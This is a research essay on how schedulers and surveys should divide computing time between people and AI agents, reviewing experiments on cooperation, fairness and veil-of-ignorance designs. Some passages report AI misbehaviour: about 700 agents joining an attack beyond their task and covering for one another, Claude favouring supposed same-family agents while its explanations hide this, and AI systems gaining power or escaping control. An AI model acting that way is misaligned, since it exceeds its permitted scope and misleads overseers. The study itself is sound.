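The table compares the main experiments. "Not specified" means that there was no clearly identified human beneficiary.

| Experiment | Does a person gain? | Own money at stake? | One-shot or repeated | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | No | Yes | Repeated | Computer players with fixed contributions | Lower contributions than with people |
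| Cogoni and colleagues | Not specified | Yes | Repeated | Scripted computer | Equal cooperation |
| von Schenk and colleagues | Varied | Yes | One-shot | Algorithm | More sharing if a person gained |
| Dev and colleagues | Not specified | Varied | One-shot | Pictured robots | Smaller gifts with real money |
| Karpus and colleagues, main US experiments | No | Yes | One-shot | AI agent described in text | More exploitation |
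| Dvorak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One-shot | ChatGPT deciding for a person | Somewhat less cooperation |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Both | Agent representing a person | Penalty only when repeated |
| Fu and colleagues | Varied | Yes | Repeated | GPT-5.4 | Fewer rejections if a person might gain |
| Wang and colleagues | Not specified | Yes | One-shot | GPT-4 with chat | No penalty for fair agents |
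| Anwar and Georgalos | Not specified | Yes | Repeated | GPT-5.2 with chat | No penalty |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No | No | One-shot | AI agent described in text | Equal favouritism |
| Espartel and colleagues | A company | No | One-shot | Customer service AI | Greater intention to be dishonest |

The best-supported explanation is whether a human benefits from what the AI agent receives, because von Schenk and colleagues and Fu and colleagues changed the payoff rule while keeping the machine the same. But Dvorak and colleagues and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people can treat AI agents and humans differently even when a human benefits.

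People also gave robots less when the money was real, though this compares different groups of students. The effect of real money is harder to isolate across the other studies, because those without it also used different tasks. For example, judging someone's answer about dots is quite different from deciding whether to report a shop's mistake.

Repetition has no consistent effect. Whether the machine responds to how people treat it may matter more. Houser and Kurzban's computers could not respond, and people contributed much less with them than with other people. GPT-5.2 and the computer in Cogoni and colleagues' study did respond, and people cooperated with them at least as much as with humans. This pattern comes from only a few studies, and even selfish people have a reason to cooperate with a responsive partner in a repeated game.

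The effect of the type of machine is the hardest to isolate. The agents that chatted played the prisoner's dilemma, while the pictured robots only received gifts. The experiments also span more than two decades, during which many people became used to talking to AI, so students who played with GPT-5.2 in 2026 differed from those who played with Houser and Kurzban's computers in much more than the type of machine they faced.

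## What would an allocation system learn from these judgments?

Software can learn to divide money by copying what people do in dictator games. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used participants' choices to train an algorithm whose decisions affected later participants. The research institute could train its scheduler in much the same way, on choices that involve both people and AI agents. But the rule it learned would depend on how the data described each agent. The data would also come from people giving up their own money, which a scheduler never does.

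### The same money under three labels

Suppose the training data show people choosing whether to keep $10 and leave the other party $2, or keep $8 and leave $6. If β is the weight on the other party's payoff and 1 − β is the weight on their own, the first option scores 10 − 8β and the second scores 8 − 2β, so the second scores higher only if β is above 1/3. A lower weight is enough when generosity costs less. Keeping $9 and leaving $6 scores 9 − 3β, which is more than 10 − 8β if β is above 1/5.

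The table applies these thresholds to the weights that von Schenk and colleagues estimated from participants' choices between pairs of divisions.

| Other party | β | Gives up $2 so that the other gets $4 more? | Gives up $1 so that the other gets $4 more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.35 | Yes (7.30 against 7.20) | Yes (7.95 against 7.20) |
| A machine earning for a person | about 0.25 | No (7.50 against 8.00) | Yes (8.25 against 8.00) |
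| A machine earning for nobody | about 0 | No (8 against 10) | No (9 against 10) |

A scheduler that copied the average participant would treat the three recipients differently, even though the sums of money are the same in every row. The result for a person is fragile because the weight of 0.35 is barely above 1/3. With a slightly lower estimate, the average participant would refuse to give up the $2. The bottom row is more reliable because the estimates for machines without a known human beneficiary were all between −0.01 and 0.05.

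The training data may not record who benefits when a machine receives a share. Most experiments with machine players didn't tell participants this, and people who aren't told share little with the machine. A scheduler trained on such data would learn a single weight near zero for all machines and apply it even to an agent whose results a colleague needs in the morning.

Adding data about machines that earn for people wouldn't solve the problem if they were still labeled only "machine". With equal amounts of data on machines that do and don't earn for people, the scheduler might learn a weight of about 0.125, halfway between the weights for the two kinds. It would then give up at most 14 cents per dollar delivered, which is too little for machines that earn for people and too much for those that don't.

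The system's own decisions could also change the behaviour it learns from. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated ultimatum games in which 100 human proposers and 100 responders tended to copy successful players. AI responders that always refused low offers moved both human groups toward fairness. AI proposers that always offered half had less effect, and none when players copied success very closely. The simulated humans followed simple rules, so real people may react differently. But if an institute keeps retraining its scheduler on new choices, some of those choices may reflect how people adapted to the previous version.

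### An allocator has no money of its own

A more basic problem is that β measures how people weigh money for themselves against money for someone else. The scheduler has to weigh Ana's hours against Ben's or an agent's, and receives none of the hours itself.

If a designer put the scheduler into the formula as a player with no hours, the scheduler would, absurdly, give nobody anything. Every recipient would have more than the scheduler, so the relevant weight would be alpha, which von Schenk and colleagues estimated at −0.07 toward a person. The score would be −0.07 times the recipient's hours, which is highest when the recipient gets none.

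A designer might instead use the β values as weights for the recipients, counting each hour for a person as 0.35 and each hour for an agent with a human beneficiary as 0.25. But if the scheduler maximizes the sum of the weighted hours, the person gets all 100 hours, because each hour adds more to the sum when it goes to the person. To avoid this, the designer could give less value to each additional hour that a party receives. With the square roots used earlier for the prioritarian sum, the person would get about 66 hours and the agent 34. With logarithms, the person would get about 58 and the agent 42. The same two weights can produce three different divisions, and dictator games with one recipient can't show which is right.

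The relative weight of the two recipients is also uncertain. Dividing 0.25 by 0.35 suggests that people count the agent's beneficiary about 71% as much as a person they deal with directly. But participants would pay about 33p to give the beneficiary a pound and 53p to give the other person a pound, which suggests 62%. Both percentages come from the same choices, none of which required a participant to choose between the two recipients.

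The lower figure for the agent also doesn't necessarily show that people think its beneficiary is owed less. Dana might keep an extra $2 by telling herself that the other party is only a machine. She gains nothing from this excuse when she divides someone else's money, so she might then treat the agent's beneficiary like anyone else. Von Schenk and colleagues found evidence of self-serving beliefs, which makes this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same people both kinds of decision.

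In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted language-model agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had each agent divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version the agent could not keep any points, and in the other it could.

Showing GPT-5.6 Terra the group names widened the gap between the two recipients by 9.6 points in favour of its own group when it could not keep points, but by only 2.3 points when it could. Across the 12 OpenAI models with a large effect when they could not keep points, the median effect fell from about six points to about two when they could.

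The drop is partly arithmetic, because an agent that keeps most of the points has few left to divide unequally. All the recipients were also AI agents, so the experiment does not show how models treat people. Still, a designer who watched these models only when their own points were at stake would have badly underestimated how unequally they divide points between others.

### How many parties are 900 copies?

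A scheduler that aims for an equal split needs a count of the parties. Suppose an institute has 100 people, 900 running copies of one AI agent and 1,000 hours of computing time. If the scheduler counts every person and every copy, each gets one hour and the copies get 90% of the total. It could instead count only the staff and the agents' human principals, meaning the people the agents act for. How much this changes the split depends on whom the copies work for.

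| Whom the 900 copies work for | Equal split per head | Equal split per human principal |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people, with nine copies each | 10 hours for each person and their agents | 10 hours for each person and their agents |
| One of the 100 people | 901 hours for that person and the agents, 1 for each colleague | 10 hours for each person, including the one with agents |
| One person outside the institute | 900 hours for the outsider, 1 for each member of staff | About 9.9 hours for each of 101 people |
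| Nobody | 900 hours for the agents, 1 for each person | 10 hours for each person, none for the agents |

More formal definitions of fairness have the same problem. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines proportionality, a common one, as giving each of *n* individuals a share they value at 1/*n* of the total or more. This rule guarantees a researcher 0.1% of the value if the copies count as individuals, which makes *n* 1,000, and 1% if they don't.

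Counting heads also rewards people for starting more copies. Suppose everyone has nine agents and one person starts another 90. That person and their agents are now 100 of 1,090 heads, so they get about 92 hours instead of 10, even though the person may have no more work to do. Universities can't create new doctoral students this quickly, so counting heads causes less trouble among people.

Even if each copy of an agent has a low weight, many copies together can receive a large share. If a copy counts for a twentieth as much as a person, 900 copies count as much as 45 people. A scheduler that divided hours between these copies and 100 people in proportion to their weights would give the copies 31% of the total. 9,000 copies would get 82%.

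Counting human principals removes the reward for making copies of an agent. But if one agent serves a laboratory of 30 people, the scheduler would need a rule for whether that agent can draw on all 30 shares. People would also have a reason to falsely name a colleague as the beneficiary of an agent that works for nobody.

Even an equal split among principals may not lead to equal results. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also discuss markets in which agents bid for resources on behalf of users. If two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation, one could give way in return for virtual currency and spend it later on something its user cares about more. If all of a person's agents had to share one budget, making copies would bring no extra purchasing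 power, but people with better agents could still get more for the same budget.

Counting principals also assumes that agents have no claims of their own. If they do, a designer would still need to decide whether 900 copies are 900 parties or one, and watching how the copies behave may not settle this. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack outside the scope of their task. Investigators found that some had sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for the others. Cassel and colleagues point out that these agents may have been helping one another, or each may have treated the whole group as itself.

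### How language models divide resources by default

An institute could use a general-purpose language model to run the queue instead of training a scheduler on human choices. Allocations would then reflect the model's own tendencies in dividing resources, which vary widely.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models make offers in ultimatum games worth between $10 and $10,000. The models sometimes played for themselves and sometimes advised a person, and the responder was either a human or another AI. The last two columns of the table show how the average offer changed, in percentage points.

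| Model | Average offer | When the responder was human | When the model advised a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −23.6 | No clear change |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | No clear change | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +6.6 | No clear change |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +12.9 | −5.3 |

Four of the models offered more to humans than to AIs, but Gemma offered much less to humans. Llama 3.3 gave away nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but usually recommended a small offer when it advised a person. An institute that switched models could therefore reverse how its system treated people and agents, even if it kept the same instructions.

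These offers reflect strategy as well as fairness, because many of the models' explanations focused on avoiding rejection. A scheduler does not face this risk, because a researcher who gets too few hours can't cancel everyone else's. The models were also fairly weak. Five of them ran on a consumer notebook, and the most recent was GPT-5 mini, so the figures may not describe newer models.

Han and colleagues compared models with the fairness judgments of 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, so a proportional share is worth at least $59. The participant gets a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73, and must say whether this is acceptable. In other versions, participants could swap their items with another pirate.

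Seven models answered the same questions, and their answers matched those of individual people only 55 to 67% of the time. The newest, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B. The models were usually stricter than people. People who saw only their own items accepted 80% of shares around or somewhat below the proportional level, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33%. When the other pirates' items were visible too, people accepted 86% of these shares and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19%.

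The strictness could be a problem for a scheduler, because a model that rejects every unequal division would have nothing to recommend when the cluster has time to finish only one of two jobs overnight. People might accept taking turns. Most models also never chose a swap that left them worse off but helped another pirate, although a substantial share of people did. However, the study had no AI recipients and its questions were about the respondent's own share, so it doesn't show how the models would divide hours between other parties.

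Han and colleagues also tried to train two models on the human answers, which is close to what the institute would do. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions, but mainly by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 27B became much less accurate on questions about swapping. Han and colleagues blame the small amount of data and do not rule out that training could work with more. For now, a scheduler trained this way might present the majority's view as if everyone agreed with it.

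Some newer models in Chen's experiments were more even-handed. When they could not keep points, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both recipients the same amount, whatever the group names. But GPT-6 Astra began to favour its own group when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members. A scheduler that reads records of past allocations might likewise continue a pattern that nobody chose.

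### Do language models favour AI over people?

Some models treat AI agents differently depending on which company's model they appear to be. Cassel and colleagues ran several workplace simulations with Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, which was close to the scheduler's situation, an agent had just enough time on a shared cluster to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived that could start only if the first gave up some of its place in the queue. Grok was the most willing to do this, followed by GPT-5.5.

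In a related test, Cassel and colleagues varied the other agent's label separately from the model behind it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but to a real copy of Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when the copy was labelled GPT-5.5. Claude rarely mentioned the label in its explanations. It usually described sharing with supposed Claude models as efficient, and refusing other models as staying focused on its own task. An administrator who read only these explanations could easily miss the favouritism.

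This matters even if AI agents have no welfare, because people use them to obtain things. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose AI agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. The lender would be treating customers unequally because of the software they chose.

In these tests every recipient was an AI agent. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, added humans to a similar experiment. They divided 64 AI agents into two groups, and each agent chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of AI agents, but stopped when told that the other group was entirely human. This is reassuring for people whom the system correctly identifies as human, but less so for a person who submits a job through an agent, because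 the system may detect only the agent.

A model may also favour AI agents because of how they write. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes experiments in which models chose between products or papers based on descriptions written by people or by a language model. The models mostly preferred the model-written descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a later analysis of these experiments, reports that models chose products described by GPT-4 between 77 and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Better writing, at least by human standards, is therefore not an obvious explanation for the models' preference.

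Żatuchin found no clear sign that models preferred their own writing to other models' writing. Across 21,828 choices, the estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the study could have missed an effect of up to about four points. If staff write their own requests for computing time and agents submit model-written ones, the agents might get priority whichever model runs the queue. But the experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and newer models may choose differently.

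The topic of a request could also matter. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. A scheduler that ranks requests by estimated value might similarly overrate those for AI research, whether they come from a person or an agent.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes the most direct comparison of human and AI welfare. It uses a model's choices between outcomes to calculate "exchange rates", or how much of one good the model treats as equal to a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o's choices gave more weight to its own wellbeing than to that of many humans, including an average middle-class American. A scheduler that used these values might put an AI agent ahead of a person who needed the hours more.

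There are reasons to doubt that it would. The choices were hypothetical, and Chen found that when the model gives up nothing, rewording the task can change a group label's effect by three to five points out of ten. GPT-4o is now an old model. Valuing its own wellbeing is also different from valuing another AI agent's, which a scheduler would have to weigh against a person's.

Some designers may leave the AI's welfare out altogether. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) has language models assign work to either a human or an AI worker. The analysis relates their choices to the difference in accuracy between the two workers and to the human's experience of the work, but not to the AI's. Leaving out the AI's experience is right if the AI has no welfare level. If it does have one, more data on these choices would not reveal the omission, because the task never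 varied the AI's experience.

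## How should people be asked what is fair between humans and AI agents?

An institute that wants neither to copy dictator-game choices nor to rely on a language model's defaults could ask people how its scheduler should divide the hours. It might start with this question:

> A computing cluster has 100 free hours tonight. How many should go to a human researcher and how many to an AI agent?

Suppose the average answer is 80 hours for the researcher and 20 for the agent. Some respondents may have assumed that nobody was waiting for the agent's results. Others may have assumed that somebody was, and still thought a machine should come second. The institute should respond very differently to these two views, but it can't tell them apart.

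### Rewriting the question

The most important missing fact is who benefits from the agent's hours, because this strongly affected generosity in earlier experiments. Respondents who have to guess may also choose the answer that suits them. Researchers should name the person who is waiting, or say that nobody is waiting.

The resource has to be something an agent can use, so computing hours are better than money or food. But if each job needs 60 hours and produces nothing until it finishes, someone who dislikes waste will give one party 60 hours whatever they think of AI agents. It is simpler to describe jobs in which every extra hour yields some results.

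Researchers should ask both spectators and staff who have their own jobs in the queue. If they ask only staff, they may mistake self-interest for a view about fairness, and if they ask only spectators, the institute may adopt a division that its staff won't accept. When the two groups disagree, the reason may be unclear. For example, if spectators award the agent 45 hours and staff award it 25, staff may be selfish, or they may know that the agent's experiments are seldom useful. Asking staff about a cluster at another institute would help to separate these explanations.

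Respondents may also assume that a person needs the hours more than a program does. To test whether need itself matters, researchers have to vary it separately from the human or AI label and show each respondent one randomly chosen version. In the invented results below, Ana has already had 50 hours this week and competes with a second party for 100 more. The figures are the hours respondents gave the second party.

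| Second party | Has had 50 hours this week | Has had 10 hours this week |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who submits his own job | 50 | 60 |
| An AI agent working for Ben | 45 | 55 |
| An AI agent with nobody waiting | 20 | 21 |

In both columns, Ben gets five fewer hours if he uses an agent. If nobody is waiting, the agent loses another 25 or 34 hours, depending on the column. A shortage adds ten hours for Ben or his agent, but only one for the agent with nobody waiting. These respondents would be giving priority to people who are worse off, but almost none to a program that is worse off. Researchers who used only the left-hand column would have missed this difference.

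Researchers also need to check what respondents believe. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, ran five studies of how people choose rules for an AI assistant. They paid participants 25p for each correct answer to two questions about the instructions, and excluded anyone who got one wrong. This removed 13% of participants in the first two studies, which used written descriptions, and 21% in another, which used a video game.

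Such checks show whether respondents misread the scenario, but not whether they believe it. A respondent can correctly repeat that nobody is waiting for the agent and still suspect that the company selling it will profit. Paying respondents for accuracy works when there is a right answer, as when Wang and colleagues rewarded students for estimating how often others had cooperated. Researchers can't score a belief about whether an agent can be badly off, so they can only ask for it. Half the respondents could state their beliefs before dividing the hours and half afterwards, since people may adjust a belief to fit a choice they have already made.

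A number also doesn't show why someone chose it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, criticise the usual way of collecting preferences for language models, in which people pick the better of two responses. The choice doesn't show why people prefer a response, how strongly they prefer it, or whether they are expressing a private taste or a view about the public good. They analysed 1,500 open-ended answers about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

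Respondents may differ just as much in what they mean by "fair", so at least one question should let them explain themselves. These explanations are hard to score, though: two people who independently coded a sample of them reached only moderate agreement (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The explanations are therefore better used to interpret the hours than to replace them.

All 1,500 answers came from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, so they may understate how much views differ. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite another project in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Participants in Nigeria took "accessible" to mean good output, while those in Japan and Germany took it to mean personalisation. Translators would need to check whether people also understand "fair" differently.

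Comparing countries also takes large samples. Karpus and colleagues could not confirm an eight-point gap between cooperation with humans and with AI agents in Japan. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a study would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

Researchers should repeat the survey, because short answers tend to reflect whatever people have recently read or experienced, and AI agents are changing quickly. Asking the same people again shows who has changed their mind. Repeat surveys should also include new people, because taking part can itself change respondents. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people who had altered their behaviour to train an AI continued to behave that way in a later session, when they were no longer training one.

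One version of the improved question would be:

> You do not work at this institute or use its computing cluster. The cluster has 100 free hours tonight. Ana, a doctoral student, has a job that could use all of them. So does an AI agent that works for Ben, another doctoral student. Ana and Ben both need their results tomorrow, and every extra hour produces more results. This week Ana has had 50 hours and Ben has had 10. How should the institute's staff program the scheduler to divide the 100 hours?

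This version is longer than the original, and mentioning Ben's 10 hours may hint that he should get more. But researchers can change each stated fact and see how the answers change, which they can't do with respondents' unstated assumptions.

### A person, a machine or its programmers

The last sentence of the improved question is about what staff should program because people may apply different standards to a machine and to the people who build it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 US adults. In their scenario, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless it is diverted to a side track, where it will kill one. Participants judged a repairman at the switch, a robot at the switch, the same robot with a mention of the company engineers who programmed it, or the engineers themselves.

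| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a mention of its programmers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The programmers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally, but approved less of the sacrifice when the engineers were mentioned. The effect is moderate and parts of it are uncertain. For example, when people were asked whether the train should be diverted, their answers for the programmed robot and for the engineers did not differ significantly from their answers for the repairman.

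Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot to sacrifice one person turns a tragic exception into a policy, and people may object to the policy. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision. The first matters more for a scheduler. If Ben's agent gets nothing tonight, staff can make up for it tomorrow, but not if a rule always puts agents last.

Applying judgments about killing to computing hours is risky, and other research on whether people hold machines to human standards has mixed results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes studies in which people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and another in which the type of agent made no difference. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff that is closer to the scheduler's problem because it concerns dividing scarce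 resources. People more often thought the decision-maker should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit when it was an AI than when it was a human.

A designer could therefore get different answers by asking what an administrator should do by hand, what the scheduler should do, or what staff should program it to do. Chen and Xie argue that choosing among these questions is a moral decision rather than a technical one. For the institute, the question about programming has the advantage of describing the decision staff are really making. It also makes later objections somewhat less likely, because people who approve of what a machine does may disapprove when they learn that someone designed it to do that.

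### Telling people that their answers train an algorithm

Telling respondents that a scheduler will learn from their answers might not be enough to make them take more care. It was not enough in an experiment by Klockmann and colleagues, in which 161 students in Frankfurt made 30 dictator-game choices each, after both players had earned their points through tedious tasks. An algorithm learned from each dictator's choices and then made one more division, which counted for as much of the pair's earnings as all 30 choices together.

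In some versions, the algorithm's training also affected a pair of strangers who would take part later. In two of these, the current players received an extra payment worth half of what the algorithm gave the later pair. Some dictators also had a 50% chance of getting the receiver's amount, instead of the dictator's, from an algorithmic decision.

| Whom the training affected | Possible swap? | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
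|---|---|---|---|
| Current pair | No | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Current and later pairs | No | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Both pairs, with the extra payment | No | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Both pairs, with the extra payment | Yes | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Current pair | Yes | 63.9% | 58.2% |

People playing the dictator in a dictator game became more generous when the algorithm they were training might treat them as the receiver, but not when their choices would affect strangers.

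Some of this is self-interest, because a dictator who may end up with the receiver's money has a reason to increase it. But in the version with a later pair and a possible swap, a purely selfish person should put a weight of only 0.1 on the receiver's money. The possible swap raised the estimated weight by 0.16 when dictators were ahead and by 0.29 when they were behind, compared with the same version without a swap. Klockmann and colleagues think the uncertainty made people focus less on their immediate interests. Each version had only 30 to 34 dictators, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but the effect of the swap in this version remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

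The experiment can't show whether training an algorithm changes behaviour, because every dictator trained one. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) included a group that did not train an AI. In two experiments, about 550 people in total responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Those who knew that their responses would train an AI rejected more of the $1 to $3 offers than those who trained nothing. In the second experiment, they rejected these offers just as often when only other people would face that AI as when they would face it themselves.

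So people will sometimes pay to teach an AI fairness even when it can't harm them. Klockmann and colleagues may have found no such effect because more money was at stake. Their dictators were playing for several euros, while rejecting an unfair offer cost a participant at most 15 cents. Rejection is also an obvious way to teach a proposer to be fair, whereas a dictator has to set an example by being generous.

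People seem to teach AI more by instinct than by plan. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from others. To make money, they should have accepted low offers, both for the immediate gain and to teach the AI to accept low offers later, but they still rejected unfair ones.

Treiman and colleagues see these changes as a problem for systems that are supposed to learn people's ordinary preferences. For the scheduler, they might be an advantage, since the institute wants to know what rule people think it should follow, not what they would do for themselves. To measure how large the change is, researchers could tell one random group that their answers will guide the scheduler and another that their answers are for research only, provided both statements are true.

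None of these experiments tested whether people would teach an algorithm to be generous to AI agents. Klockmann and colleagues used only human receivers. Treiman and colleagues included AI proposers, and participants accepted AI offers about as often as human ones. But a responder who rejects an AI's low offer is not giving the AI anything.

### Could you be the AI agent?

The possible swap is a mild version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will occupy in it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) proposes choosing principles for AI this way, and suggests that people might then favour egalitarian or prioritarian ones.

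Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea with a tree-harvesting game. Each participant belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for every tree in their own field. The participant chose a principle for the AI assistant to follow, either helping the players in the poorest fields or collecting as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those in the richest. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others chose behind the veil.

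In a study with 890 people, those who chose behind the veil, without knowing their own position, were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. Their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high, which would be enough to raise support from 50% to 72%. Some participants who had received help under this principle were then asked to choose again while in a rich field, where it would cost them money. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% chose it again, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

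The other three players were computer bots in every study, but participants knew this only in the fourth. Those participants still chose to help the worst off more often behind the veil. This is not clear evidence of fairness toward bots, because a participant who may end up in a poor field also has a selfish reason to want help there. Participants who knew about the bots mentioned fairness less often, and the veil no longer made them significantly more likely to stick with their choice when it put them at a disadvantage. We would expect this if the veil had created a weaker commitment to fairness, but the study had only 253 participants and could have missed a real effect.

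In these games, participants could end up in a bot's field but could not become a bot. It is harder to say whether a veil of ignorance may include the possibility of becoming one. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a review of deliberate ignorance, the people behind Rawls's veil know only what they share as free and equal moral persons, and an AI agent does not obviously qualify as such a person. But Philosophy Now's *Expanding the Original Position to Animals* argues that there is no good reason to consider only human lives behind the veil, and someone could make the same argument for an AI agent that can suffer.

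The veil of ignorance doesn't work for an agent that feels nothing. People behind the veil protect themselves against ending up in a bad position, and being that agent would not be bad for anyone. Respondents who try to imagine it will probably picture a person trapped in a machine, so their answers will reflect feelings the agent doesn't have. Another problem is that the answers can depend on how many copies of an agent exist. If an institute has 100 people and 900 copies of an agent, and each position is equally likely, a respondent has a 90% chance of being a copy, so a self-interested respondent would give the copies nearly everything.

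Researchers could avoid this by using two veils of ignorance. Behind the first, respondents might be Ana or Ben but don't know which of them relies on an agent. Both positions belong to people, so researchers can pay respondents according to the position they draw. Behind the second, respondents might also be the agent, and researchers ask them to suppose that it can suffer. The second veil can only be a thought experiment, but a difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the rule people choose depends on whether the agent has claims of its own.

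The wording of the principles can also affect people's choices. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the outcomes, they no longer found a significant effect of the veil of ignorance on those choices. So a principle described as helping "the most disadvantaged people" might get a different response from one described as helping "the most disadvantaged users", and only the second phrase clearly allows for an AI agent.

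### What should a designer do with the answers?

After a well-designed survey, the institute would still have to choose whether to follow people's judgments as they stand, correct them for error and self-interest, or count only human claims and treat each agent as a proxy for its principal.

The best argument for following people's judgments is that the scheduler's designer has no special authority over what is fair. Weidinger and colleagues warn against developers building their own moral beliefs into systems that affect a society whose members disagree about values. Staff also have to live with the division, and may accept it more readily if it reflects their views.

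The main objection is that there may be no single view to follow. Baum (2020) argues that anyone who wants an AI to act on society's combined views must first decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. If 60% of staff would give an agent no hours and 40% would give it 50, the average is 20, which nobody chose, and the median is zero. Asking more people can't settle which figure to use. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further, arguing that crowdsourced judgments don't provide enough justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

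Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that combined views can also be manipulated. A company that sells AI agents, for instance, would have a reason to persuade the public that agents deserve a larger share.

The main reason for correcting people's judgments comes from Klockmann and colleagues, who argue that most people are not ideal models of ethical behaviour. They recommend giving machines explicit ethical rules instead of simply adding up human choices. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a deeper doubt based on evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that if people have a moral belief because it helped their ancestors survive, this is a reason to question whether it is true. Evolution could well explain why people favour their own kind, but it could also explain why they care for others.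 A designer who discarded every judgment with an evolutionary explanation might have none left.

The main objection to correcting people's fairness judgments is that someone has to decide what counts as an error. Some errors are easy to handle. If respondents think nobody is waiting when someone is, researchers can tell them and ask again. If respondents have their own jobs in the queue, researchers can instead ask people who have no stake. But the view that an agent's own interests count for little may be a considered moral judgment, and researchers can't show from a survey that it is a bias. A designer who overrules it is imposing values. The safest form of correction is probably to give respondents the facts, remove their stake, and then leave their answers unchanged.

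Counting only human claims has practical advantages. The institute knows who the claimants are, nobody gains hours by starting more copies of an agent, and staff can explain the result to everyone whose claim counts. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) treats AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims. He argues that telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved. He does not say that only humans have claims, but a scheduler could apply his idea to Ana and Ben without first deciding whether Ben's agent has any.

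*Why digital minds could be a big deal* adds the safety concern that AI systems could exploit badly designed protections to gain power or escape human control. A scheduler that gave agents hours for the agents' own sake would reward those that argued most persuasively that they needed the hours.

The main objection to a rule that counts only humans is that some AI systems may have claims of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds whose claims to resources might be far stronger than any human's. If such minds exist, the rule would ignore those with the most at stake.

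Treating agents as proxies also conflicts with how people behave. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treat a partner worse when ChatGPT decides for that partner. An institute that asked respondents about Ben's agent could therefore give Ben too few hours. In the invented survey results, it should use the 50 or 60 hours that respondents gave Ben, not the 45 or 55 they gave his agent.

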